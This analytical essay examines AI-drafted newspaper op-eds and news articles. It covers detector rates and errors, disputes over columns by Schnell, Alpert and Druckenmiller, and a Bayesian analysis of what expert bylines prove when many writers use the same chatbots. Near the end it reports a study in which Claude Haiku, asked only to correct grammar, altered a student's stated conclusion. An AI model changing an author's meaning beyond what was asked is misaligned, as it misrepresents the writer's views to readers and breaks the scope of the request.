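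The team collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in all. The rate was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic, and much of that was presumably routine automation. Articles on war and conflict had a rate of 4.3%.

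A second collection, closer to policy debate, holds 44,803 opinion pieces that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. The share flagged as mixed or AI-generated rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for news articles in the same papers. Over a year, the share grew fastest in pieces on crime and law, about 31-fold. It was highest in pieces on science and technology, where it rose from 1.2% to 9.0%.

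Staff columnists wrote very few of the flagged pieces. Pangram flagged at least one piece by 219 of the 9,863 opinion writers, and most of the 219 were occasional contributors. They included Nobel laureates, senators and governors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Russell and colleagues suggest that guests lack the editors and colleagues a newsroom provides. Many guests would probably also once have asked an aide to write the piece.

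AI-written text can also get into an article that a reporter wrote without AI. The *Calexico Chronicle* ran a story about a grant for shade and greenery at local schools. Pangram labelled it human-written, but Russell and colleagues think a chatbot produced a quotation in it. The reporter probably received the quotation as a prepared statement and had no reason to doubt it.

Newspapers rarely tell readers when an article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged news articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. The abstract for the 2026 conference version gives an earlier count of five disclosures among 100 articles.

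The team also checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. The comparison is unadjusted, and AI-generated articles are more common at small papers, which may make more mistakes anyway. The articles were also news reports, so the 41% should not be applied to op-eds. Still, small newsrooms alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap, which suggests that many editors and reporters do not verify what a model adds.

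By June 2026 the team's website, AI News Audit (2025), had extended the opinion collection to 53,138 articles and run all of them through a newer version of Pangram.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, a report for the news site Semafor, tested a smaller sample made up only of guest columns, 310 that the same three newspapers had published over the previous month. Pangram put the AI share at 80% or more in 10 columns and found some AI text in another 40. Together these make up 16% of the sample, over three times the rate that the academic team had found a year earlier. The two rates don't show that the practice tripled in a year, because much of the difference may come from the academic team's inclusion of staff columnists, who hardly ever trigger the detector.

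Albergotti was surprised that the number was so low, and remarked that the other 260 writers had used their own brains, or "perhaps the brains of an underling". A detector cannot identify the work of a human ghostwriter, so none of these figures measures how many columns the signers wrote themselves.

### What a detector can establish

If a detector with a false-positive rate of f tests N human-written columns, it should wrongly flag about N × f of them as AI-written. The table applies four rates to 310 columns, as though people had written them all.

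| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Expected false flags among 310 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Pangram's spokesperson, to Semafor | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.08% | A University of Chicago audit by Jabarian and Imas | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.10% | Opinion pieces from before December 2022 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 1% | A pessimistic assumption | 3.1 | 96% |

The 0.10% false positive rate is the most relevant to op-eds. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write one, and it flagged five. Even if the rate were 1%, only about three of Semafor's 50 flags would be mistakes, so Semafor's overall count is fairly reliable.

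The same false-positive rate matters more in a large collection where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged about 430 of the 44,803 opinion pieces. At a rate of 0.10%, about 45 of those flags would be wrong, or roughly one in ten, and the proportion would be higher among the early pieces. An editor who tests every submission for years should expect to wrongly accuse a writer eventually.

Error rates also vary with the writer. Stanford researchers tested seven detectors in 2023 and found that they often flagged English essays by non-native speakers. Pangram was not among the seven, and there is little evidence on it. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports a test by the blogger Cremieux, who ran 150 pre-2024 articles from the *Pan African Review* through Pangram and found that it flagged none. That sample can rule out a false-positive rate above about 2%, but not one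 of 1%, which would still be a hundred times the company's figure. The result would mean less if Pangram had trained on those articles, an objection that Cremieux discusses. People who write for a policy journal are also likely to be more fluent than students taking an English exam.

An AI detector can score the same text differently depending on how it is split. The essayist deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes a 300-word passage that Pangram scored as 100% AI with high confidence. Pangram scored the full essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, as 100% human. DeBoer, who says that no language model wrote or edited the essay, then found that smaller pieces of the passage also scored as human. A reader who pastes one suspicious paragraph into the detector is therefore running a weaker test than one who submits the whole article.

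Detectors also give conflicting results. Russell and colleagues ran another commercial detector, GPTZero, on 500 news articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that it had not. GPTZero matched Pangram's result on 490 of the unflagged articles but only 392 of the flagged ones. The researchers attributed most of the differences to how the two programs handle texts that mix human and AI writing.

In the summer of 2025, Pangram labelled 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces in the three national papers as mixed. An expert may get that label by writing a whole column and having a chatbot polish half of it, or by asking a chatbot for a column on a topic and rewriting half of it. The expert supplied all the ideas in the first case and perhaps none in the second. But a detector analyses only the finished text, so if both routes led to the same text, no detector could tell them apart, however accurate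 it was.

Writers who receive the mixed label usually say they used AI only for editing. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a mathematics professor gave this account after Pangram flagged part of an op-ed about falling academic standards. Kate Gilgan, who wrote a "Modern Love" column for *The New York Times*, said she had consulted several chatbots for "inspiration and guidance and correction" without pasting in their words (Landymore, *Study*). If so, some of the ideas may have come from a model even where the sentences were Gilgan's own. Spero told CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) that "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human", but the program classifies wording, which may not come from the person who had the idea.

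### The Schnell and Alpert columns

Two disputes from 2026 show how much detector scores and other evidence can establish. Santiago Schnell was provost, or chief academic officer, of Dartmouth College when he published a *Washington Post* column about AI cheating in August, arguing that a degree should show what students can do without AI. Pangram scored the column as 100% AI. Schnell told Albergotti that he had written it "based on my own thinking" and then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments, check the grammar and submit it. He said *Post* editors had revised it several times. Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, also noted evidence that detectors are biased against non-native speakers of English.

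Dartmouth's student newspaper, *The Dartmouth*, then tested Schnell's other work and reported a median AI share of 96% for the articles and opinion pieces he had published that year (*Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’*, 2026). His writing from before ChatGPT's release scored as human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). This undercuts the explanation that the detector was biased against non-native English writers, since English was not his first language then either. Schnell emailed the newspaper to say that he used AI for copyediting and clarity, and a detector flagged that email too. He answered that he had "developed the substance and wrote a draft" before using an AI tool on it. He also denied that AI had replaced his judgement or authorship, according to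 Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost’s “AI Dependency” Sparks Backlash* (2026).

Dartmouth's president appointed a committee of five to investigate. For its report, Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), the committee read Schnell's correspondence and the logs of his conversations with Claude on Dartmouth's own account. Unusually, it did not use Pangram or any other AI tool. The conversations concerned a paper on chemical kinetics, of which Schnell was the sole author. He had asked Claude to write a mock referee's report, correct the manuscript files and say whether any scientific problem should stop him submitting. He had also asked ChatGPT to write a response, apparently to the journal's reviewers, and Claude to check it. DesignWrite's ghostwriter once answered reviewers for the academics who signed Wyeth's papers, although that writer was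 defending a paying client's product.

The published paper did not mention AI. In October, Schnell wrote to the journal that ChatGPT had helped with the language, the code and consistency checks, but he did not mention Claude. The committee found that he had used AI to "meaningfully alter" his writing, had broken the *Post*'s policy by not disclosing it, and had not been forthcoming. He resigned the next day. Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) describes the resignation as his own decision.

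None of this settles who thought of the argument in the *Post* column. Schnell did not give the committee the logs of his personal chatbot accounts, which he had used for his public writing. If he gave ChatGPT a complete draft, the column could contain nearly all of his thinking, and a heavy rewrite could still have produced a score of 100%. If he gave it a few lines, the column could contain little of his thinking. The prompts would show which happened, but only Schnell and perhaps OpenAI can produce them.

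On 25 November 2026 *The New York Times* published an essay by Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist who writes often for newspapers, arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results that put the AI share above 70%, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same figure. Several of Alpert's other pieces from 2026 scored above 90%, and a few scored 100%. His pieces from the 2010s, including one in the *Times* in 2012, scored as entirely human. Alpert denies using any AI.

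"I wrote the article myself," Alpert told Harrison Dupré. He said he sometimes accepted spelling and grammar suggestions from his email or word processor, that *Times* editors had revised the essay several times, and that his style had changed over the years. He suspected some of the criticism was politically motivated, and asked whether writers would now have to document how they work in case someone accuses them.

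Alpert's scores are hard to explain as chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.10%, even two wrong flags on separate pieces would be a one-in-a-million event if the errors were independent, though they are not, because a detector that misreads a writer's style once will probably misread it again. The older pieces show that the detector did not misread his earlier style, but they cannot show whether it misreads his current one. The scores are strong evidence of AI wording, but nobody has published the kind of evidence that the Dartmouth committee had. Even if the scores are right, they do not contradict his statement that the essay reflects views he has written and spoken about for years. Dated drafts or the document's revision history would do more to answer the accusation than another detector.

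### Complaints, public comments and official documents

Policy debate also takes place in documents that few newspaper readers see. US agencies generally must invite public comments before they adopt a rule and respond to the significant ones. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them, and they made up more than half of all the comments received. He then told the agency and withdrew them. People he asked to tell the machine-written comments from the human ones did no better than chance. The model he used was far weaker than current chatbots.

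The best figures on actual use concern consumer complaints. In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 687,241 complaints to the US regulator of financial products. They estimated that a language model had helped to write about 18% of the text by late 2024. The figure was up to 24% for corporate press releases and nearly 14% for United Nations press releases. Their method uses word frequencies to estimate one share for a whole collection, so it doesn't identify which individuals used a model. Like the mixed label, it has trouble separating light editing from expansion.

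Consumer complaints are a poor model for expert testimony. A bank customer who asks a chatbot to write up a dispute is usually the only person who knows the facts, and supplies them in the prompt. Shin, Kim and Shin (2025) found that complaints apparently written with AI were more likely to win some relief, which may benefit people who write badly. A think tank's submission on the effects of a rule is different because its readers want the evidence behind the claims, and a model can produce claims without any.

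### Whether expanded arguments persuade

Op-eds can change readers' minds. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The long-lasting effects of newspaper op-eds on public opinion*, randomly assigned members of the public and policy professionals to read one of five op-eds or none. Readers moved towards the writer's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. The op-eds barely affected opinions on other subjects, which suggests people were responding to the arguments.

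In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Hui Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 participants, who read either a neutral text or a persuasive message on a policy such as a carbon tax or an assault weapons ban. Messages written by a model changed opinions about as much as messages written by ordinary people. Participants who found the AI messages persuasive tended to credit the author with facts, logic and a dispassionate tone. Readers expect the same from an expert, so when they see an economist's name above a column expanded by AI, they have little reason to suspect that the economist did not supply those qualities.

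The comparison was with ordinary people, so a practised expert might still write a more persuasive column than a chatbot. Other experiments that Russell and colleagues cite found models more persuasive than people, but those were live conversations, where the model could answer each person's objections, as a printed column cannot. The evidence therefore shows that a column can keep its effect on readers when a model supplies most of its content, but not that AI expansion makes an op-ed more persuasive.

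## What a signature tells the reader: the evidential value of a byline

An op-ed can persuade readers even when a model wrote most of it. How much it should persuade them depends partly on the byline, and probability theory offers a way to work out how much the byline should count.

When an expert signs a column asserting a claim, the signature's evidential value is how far it should move a reader's belief in that claim. The likelihood ratio measures this value. It is the probability that the expert would sign if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would sign if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. If the expert was equally likely to sign either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader's belief should not change.

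### One signature

The probabilities in this example and the next are illustrative. A careful expert signs true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2. The expert rejects some true claims because the evidence looks thin, and accepts some false ones because the evidence misleads. The ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 is 4, so a reader who started at even odds should give a signed claim odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

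A guest author skims the draft and likes to be published, so only a glaring mistake would stop them from signing. They sign true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.6. The signature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the reader's probability that a claim is true from 0.50 to 0.60.

Readers usually can't tell whether a signer is a guest. If 30% of the experts who might sign are guests, the probability of a signature is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83 on a true claim and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32 on a false one.

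| Signer | Signs if true | Signs if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Guest author | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Unknown, 30% guests | 0.83 | 0.32 | 2.6 | 0.72 |

The careful expert's column deserves a belief of 0.80 and the guest's deserves 0.60, but readers give both 0.72. Guests therefore gain credibility at the expense of careful colleagues, who have done nothing differently. Guests also sign more readily, so in this example they account for 39% of signatures.

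The 30% figure is invented, though surveys of medical journals found guest authors on nearly a fifth of articles. Nobody knows how common they are on AI-drafted columns. The calculation depends on how carefully the signer checks the claims, not on who chose the words. AI expansion makes a signature weaker evidence only if it turns careful signers into guest authors. It probably does sometimes, because it removes most of the work that used to come before signing.

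### Several signatures

Independent signatures multiply. Five careful experts who reach the same conclusion separately give a ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, and a belief of 99.9%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five columns rest on one shared draft, which only one expert checked. If they do, the five signatures appear together or not at all, so they provide only as much evidence as one. The probability of seeing all five is 0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.564 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.2⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.100 if it is false, a ratio of about 5.6.

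| Chance of one shared draft | Likelihood ratio of five signatures | Belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 143 | 0.993 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.80 |

Even a 1% chance that five experts signed a shared draft greatly reduces the likelihood ratio their signatures provide. Five careful experts working separately would all sign the same false claim about three times in 10,000, so if a reader sees five signatures on a false claim, a shared draft is a much more likely explanation, even when shared drafts are rare.

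The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out the general rule while asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Let X and Y stand for two experts' each believing a claim H. The likelihood ratio of their agreement splits into two parts:

P(X,Y|H) / P(X,Y|¬H) = [P(X|H) / P(X|¬H)] × [P(Y|X,H) / P(Y|X,¬H)]

The first bracket is what X's opinion is worth alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right.

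Goldman described two ways that can happen. Y may reach the belief without X, as a second eyewitness does, or may hear X's reasons, look for objections that X missed and find that they fail. Experts who all start from the same chatbot draft can no longer do the first, but they can still do the second. If five guests read the same draft and would each notice different mistakes, their ratios of 1.5 multiply to 7.6, which is more than a single careful expert provides. If they would all miss the same mistakes, the four extra signatures add no evidence.

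Philosophers disagree about what to assume when nobody knows how the experts are connected. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's model of rational consensus gives some weight to everyone whose opinion a person respects. Goldman pointed out that the model would give weight to each of a leader's clones, so their combined influence would grow with their number. In a reply that Goldman printed in a footnote, John Pollock defended counting each expert separately by default. He argued that if we know nothing about whether a factor matters, we may provisionally treat it as irrelevant, so without evidence of a connection, one expert's opinion should not affect the probability of another's. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often share influences, and that laypeople can know this.

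Goldman's answer fits the medical cases better. A doctor who knew nothing of DesignWrite and read several of its reviews for Wyeth under different academics' names would have been reasonable to follow Pollock's rule, but would have mistakenly counted one company's message several times. The rule is harder to apply to AI-drafted text, because it covers only factors about which the reader knows nothing, and many readers now know that experts use the same few chatbots.

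If hundreds of economists tried several AI models and settled on one, their choice is some evidence that the model is good. But a reader should count that evidence only once, however many columns the economists then publish with it.

The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives an everyday example of the problem. David decides that people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve. David can find this out by asking them, whereas a reader of two columns that drew on the same model usually can't ask the writers.

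### How alike AI-assisted texts are

The shared draft in the example is a simplification, since two experts who ask a chatbot for a column get different drafts. What matters is how much the reasons and mistakes in those drafts overlap.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, measured the first of these. They took questions from a *New York Times* series in which several writers answered each one, and gave them to models from five companies. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping up basic hygiene but not pursuing total sterility, a position that two of the nine human writers also took. Across 195 debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The newspaper presumably chose contributors who would disagree, which would raise the human figure.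 The models also had only the question to work from, whereas an expert would at least choose a side.

A further test came closer to AI expansion. The researchers gave the models a human writer's main argument, a short biography and the tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. In 16 debates where several people had reached the same conclusion, 41.0% of the supporting points people chose themselves were unique, compared with an average of 18.4% when one model wrote for each person in turn. Sixteen debates is a small sample, and another model sorted the points. That model agreed with human annotators on 93% of the main-argument pairs they checked, but there it only had to say whether two arguments substantially overlapped. Still, if the result holds for experts, their agreement is weaker evidence when a model expands their arguments. Economists who oppose free buses for five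 different reasons provide more evidence than economists who all sign the same reason, and using a model seems to push them towards the same one.

Broader measures of similarity are harder to interpret. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticized a well-known 2025 paper for comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated ones, since any two answers to one question resemble each other. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas passed the 2025 paper's threshold for convergence. The 2025 paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some sameness remained. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors for time, and 80.5% of them compared it to a river.

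Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the 2025 paper had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) included human answers, but used different questions and models. The team scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from two different models averaged 0.750, and answers from two different people averaged 0.657. The gap appeared in 12 of 13 languages, all except Basque. However, the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and the team checked the effect of length only for repeated answers from a single model.

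These studies mostly concern text that a model wrote by itself. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compared essays by people with and without access to a chatbot. The essays varied about equally within every group of participants, while essays written entirely by AI varied 63.6% less than the unaided human essays. So using a chatbot does not necessarily make experts' columns alike. How similar they become probably depends on how much of the thinking each expert does.

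Shared mistakes matter more than shared wording. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions. This suggests that experts who use different companies' models are still not independent, though the figure overstates the problem because forecasters are wrong in the same direction whenever an outcome surprises everyone. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no connection to each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that hard questions alone can make models agree more than chance would predict, so whether they agree "too much" depends on the baseline.

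Still, even modest correlation makes agreement among judges less reliable. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority of independent judges, each better than chance, is more accurate than one judge. In a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 advisers were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. At a correlation of 0.2 this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66. Each time, the panel's agreement would look like complete certainty to someone consulting it.

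### What fluent prose used to show

Before chatbots, a well-written text was some evidence that its writer understood the subject. Economists call this a costly signal, following Michael Spence's work in 1973. Such a signal separates people who have a quality from those who lack it only if it is easier for the first group to produce. Someone who understood a subject could write clearly about it in an afternoon, while someone who did not would need far longer and might still fail.

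The best evidence of what happens when writing takes little effort comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before language models spread, tailoring a proposal to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted this, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

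Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it gave some workers a tool that wrote their cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell the two kinds apart. As the 30% example predicts, careful writers lost credit because others used the tool.

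How much harm follows is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without the signal and found that employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues studied the market after the tool arrived and found no change in overall hiring or in how often workers completed jobs, though they regard this as preliminary. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. This helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers.

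Something similar seems to have happened in science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, the relationship was reversed. The study identified AI use from abstracts, and its data end in June 2024, so the result may not describe current models. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions, which would again favour people who are already known.

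Medical ghostwriting already let academics put their names on good prose without the effort of writing it, but it cost $20,000 or more an article. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) distinguishes ghostwriting from AI drafting because people can effectively identify ghostwriting as fake. That doesn't fit the Wyeth papers well, since it took a lawsuit to expose them. Price is a better distinction. Almost anyone can afford a chatbot, but few people could afford DesignWrite, so most academics had to write their own reviews and readers could still learn something about an author's effort from the prose.

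Readers of op-eds may have lost less than employers did, because newspaper editors have long improved weak prose. Goldman also warned in 2001 that "stylistic polish" can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are.

### Goldman's five cues after AI drafting

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. AI drafting affects each differently.

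When a reader can follow an argument's premises and see that they support the conclusion, it makes no difference who wrote it. More often the reader cannot judge the premises and looks at how the expert argues. Goldman thought a layperson could reasonably infer that an expert who answers every objection knows more than an opponent who answers none. This inference no longer works well in print, because a chatbot can supply a rebuttal to either side, but it still works in a live debate or under cross-examination.

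Agreement has become weaker evidence for the reasons already given. Credentials still show what someone can do, but not whether they used that ability in a particular piece. Santiago Schnell really was a university provost, but readers of the *Washington Post* could not tell from that how much of his column came from him.

The signer's interests are the one cue for which AI drafting is clearly better than medical ghostwriting. Goldman cited a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Unlike a hidden company writer, a chatbot leaves the signer's interests as visible as before. But the model may have its own leanings, and a leaning that runs through many experts' columns resembles the field-wide bias that Goldman thought laypeople would have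 great difficulty detecting.

Goldman thought track records might be the best cue. A layperson cannot calculate an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can check whether the astronomer was right. The same check works on an AI-drafted forecast, because a forecast is right or wrong whoever drafted it. However, a record someone built working alone is weaker evidence about columns drafted with a model, and a record built with one model may not carry over to the next. Many op-eds also make no claim that readers could check. Employers on Freelancer.com could fall back on reputation scores because every job ended with a rating, but newspaper columns have no such ratings.

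### The claim and the expert's opinion

So far I have assumed that only the expert makes the text reliable, but a strong model could too. Suppose a model asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, and the expert signs whatever the model writes. The signature adds no evidence, but the text has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a reader who starts at even odds should assign the claim a probability of 0.90. That is higher than the 0.80 from a careful expert working alone, so a reader who only wants to know about buses is better off.

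There is some indirect evidence that AI makes experts' columns more accurate. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI wrote essays that scored 0.34 standard deviations higher. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI cited more recent and less famous work, which may mean they were finding papers they would otherwise have missed. But essay scores do not measure accuracy, and there seems to be no direct test of whether AI has this effect on experts' columns. The case that it does will probably get stronger as models improve.

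Even then, the gain would not extend to the column's main claim. The transport economist in the earlier example asked for an op-ed against free buses, and a model will usually write one whether or not free buses are a good idea. On that claim, the model is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, with a ratio of about 1, and any evidence has to come from the economist. The model's knowledge can add evidence only for the supporting claims, such as how many new passengers used to walk. Readers may therefore have better grounds for trusting the column's statistics than its conclusion, roughly the reverse of how people usually read an op-ed. But the model also picked those statistics to suit the side it was given, so they could all be accurate and still mislead.

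Readers often want to know what the expert thinks, as when they read Stanley Druckenmiller's column or a count of how many economists support a policy. A text can be good evidence that a claim is true but poor evidence that its signer believes it. A more accurate AI model would not fix this, because it would write the same accurate sentence for a signer who had never considered the matter.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI-assisted text reflects its author's views. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without a chatbot to write an essay that took no side. Heavy users also said their essays were less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them. Light users' essays resembled the unaided ones. People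 chose how much to use the chatbot, so those without firm opinions may have relied on it more.

The team then had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. People revising their own drafts had made small changes in various directions. All three models made larger changes, towards support for self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The models also had a teacher's comments on each draft, which may explain some of the new content, but the shifts were larger without the comments.

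This matters for experts who say they used AI only to tidy their language, as several did when a detector flagged their columns. They may be telling the truth about what they asked for and still have signed an opinion slightly different from their own. Their notes or first draft would be better evidence of their view than the finished column. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* includes the blunt request "Just give me the prompt."

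## Whether signing a text makes it one's own testimony

Someone who asks for the prompt assumes an AI-drafted column is not yet the signer's own statement. Stanley Druckenmiller disagrees. "My name is on the piece," he told a reporter in August 2026. "It's my message." Paul Gigot, his editor at *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed with him and published his reasons.

### The bond market column

On 19 August 2026 the US Treasury said it would double its purchases of its own long-dated bonds, to $4 billion at a time. Such buybacks raise the bonds' price, which lowers their yield, the return a buyer at that price can expect. The yield on 30-year bonds had just reached its highest level in nearly 20 years. According to The Standard's *US Treasury buybacks a mistake costing credibility says Druckenmiller*, the announcement set off a rally that soon reversed.

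Druckenmiller, who founded the hedge fund Duquesne Capital, responded the following Monday with a column headed "Let the Bond Market Speak". He called the long bond yield the most important price in the world and the buybacks a mistake. He argued that a government that starts defending a price risks having to make ever larger purchases to hold it. The column drew extra attention because Druckenmiller and Bessent had both worked for the investor George Soros, and some people describe Druckenmiller as Bessent's mentor.

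Readers also noticed that lines such as "There is a quieter cost, too" sounded like a chatbot, and the AI detector Pangram scored the whole column as AI. In NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller said that he now wrote everything with AI, and that there was a reason he had switched from studying English to economics. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. That is compatible with Pangram's score, because a detector evaluates only the published text.

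Gigot said in a statement the same day that "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion". Later that week he defended the decision in a column and mocked the critics as "media pharisees". The *Journal*'s reporters work under separate rules, and LoGiurato (2026), in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, reported that newsroom staff and the paper's union had raised concerns about the precedent.

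### Gigot's defence

Roush (2026), in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, quotes Gigot's column at length. The argument has three premises:

1. What matters in an op-ed is "the ultimate argument the author makes and stands behind", together with the author's standing to make it.
2. Outside contributors, especially politicians and chief executives, have long used speechwriters or hired writing firms.
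3. Using AI to streamline an essay does not differ from this in any way that matters.

Gigot concluded that the ideas were Druckenmiller's and that the column served readers. He suspected that human staff had helped with Druckenmiller's earlier pieces for the paper, and he thought AI had simply taken their place.

Under the first premise, a person must make an argument and stand behind it. Druckenmiller plainly stood behind his. But the academics who signed DesignWrite's reviews for Wyeth also stood behind arguments, and a company had made those. So a good deal depends on whether Druckenmiller made the argument, and "original" cannot just mean new. Spiers, who writes opinion pieces for *The New York Times*, points out in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that the column repeated what most of Wall Street already believed about trying to control the bond market. Spiers thought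 it interesting only because it came from Druckenmiller, Bessent's former mentor.

Gigot's evidence that the argument was Druckenmiller's own was a relationship of many years. That is good evidence that Druckenmiller held its conclusion. The signature is also strong evidence that he opposed the buybacks, because an investor who approved of them would hardly attack a former colleague over them in a national newspaper.

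Readers learn much less from it about the steps in between. Four days after the column appeared, the *Journal* printed a reply, *Gag Treasury, You Gag the Market, Too* (2026), which argued that there was a logical flaw in what it called Druckenmiller's core argument. The Treasury, like any issuer of securities, is itself part of the market, the reply said, so its decisions to retire bonds are as legitimate as anyone else's trades. Readers can weigh that objection whoever thought of the original argument, but they cannot tell whether it answers the reasoning that convinced Druckenmiller or reasoning that a model supplied to fit his conclusion.

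The third premise is hard to reconcile with the *Journal*'s own rules. Gigot forbids his opinion staff to let AI draft columns or editorials, because readers need to know that the staff are not "subcontracting our ideas or prose" to a machine. He adds that young writers have to learn to write for themselves, and that half the fun of reading the columnist Holman Jenkins is his style.

Gigot's different treatment of staff writers and guests is partly consistent. Readers don't generally turn to a hedge fund manager for his prose style, and Druckenmiller is not learning the trade. But Gigot's rule also covers ideas. If a staff writer who lets a model draft a column may be subcontracting the ideas in it, so may a guest. The guest follows the rule only if he had the ideas first and the model just put them into words, and an editor has to ask to find that out. According to To Vima, Gigot questioned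 whether newspapers should have to interrogate every contributor about exactly how they used a chatbot. He could vouch for Druckenmiller because he knew him, but his rule gives an editor little help with a contributor the editor doesn't know.

Druckenmiller's comparison with a calculator has a similar weakness. Spiers objects that calculators are better than people at sums, whereas chatbots are not better at writing, and that an op-ed reader wants one particular person's opinion. The first objection will weaken as models improve. A more lasting difference is that a sum has one right answer, whereas a model asked for a column against buybacks picks one of thousands of acceptable answers.

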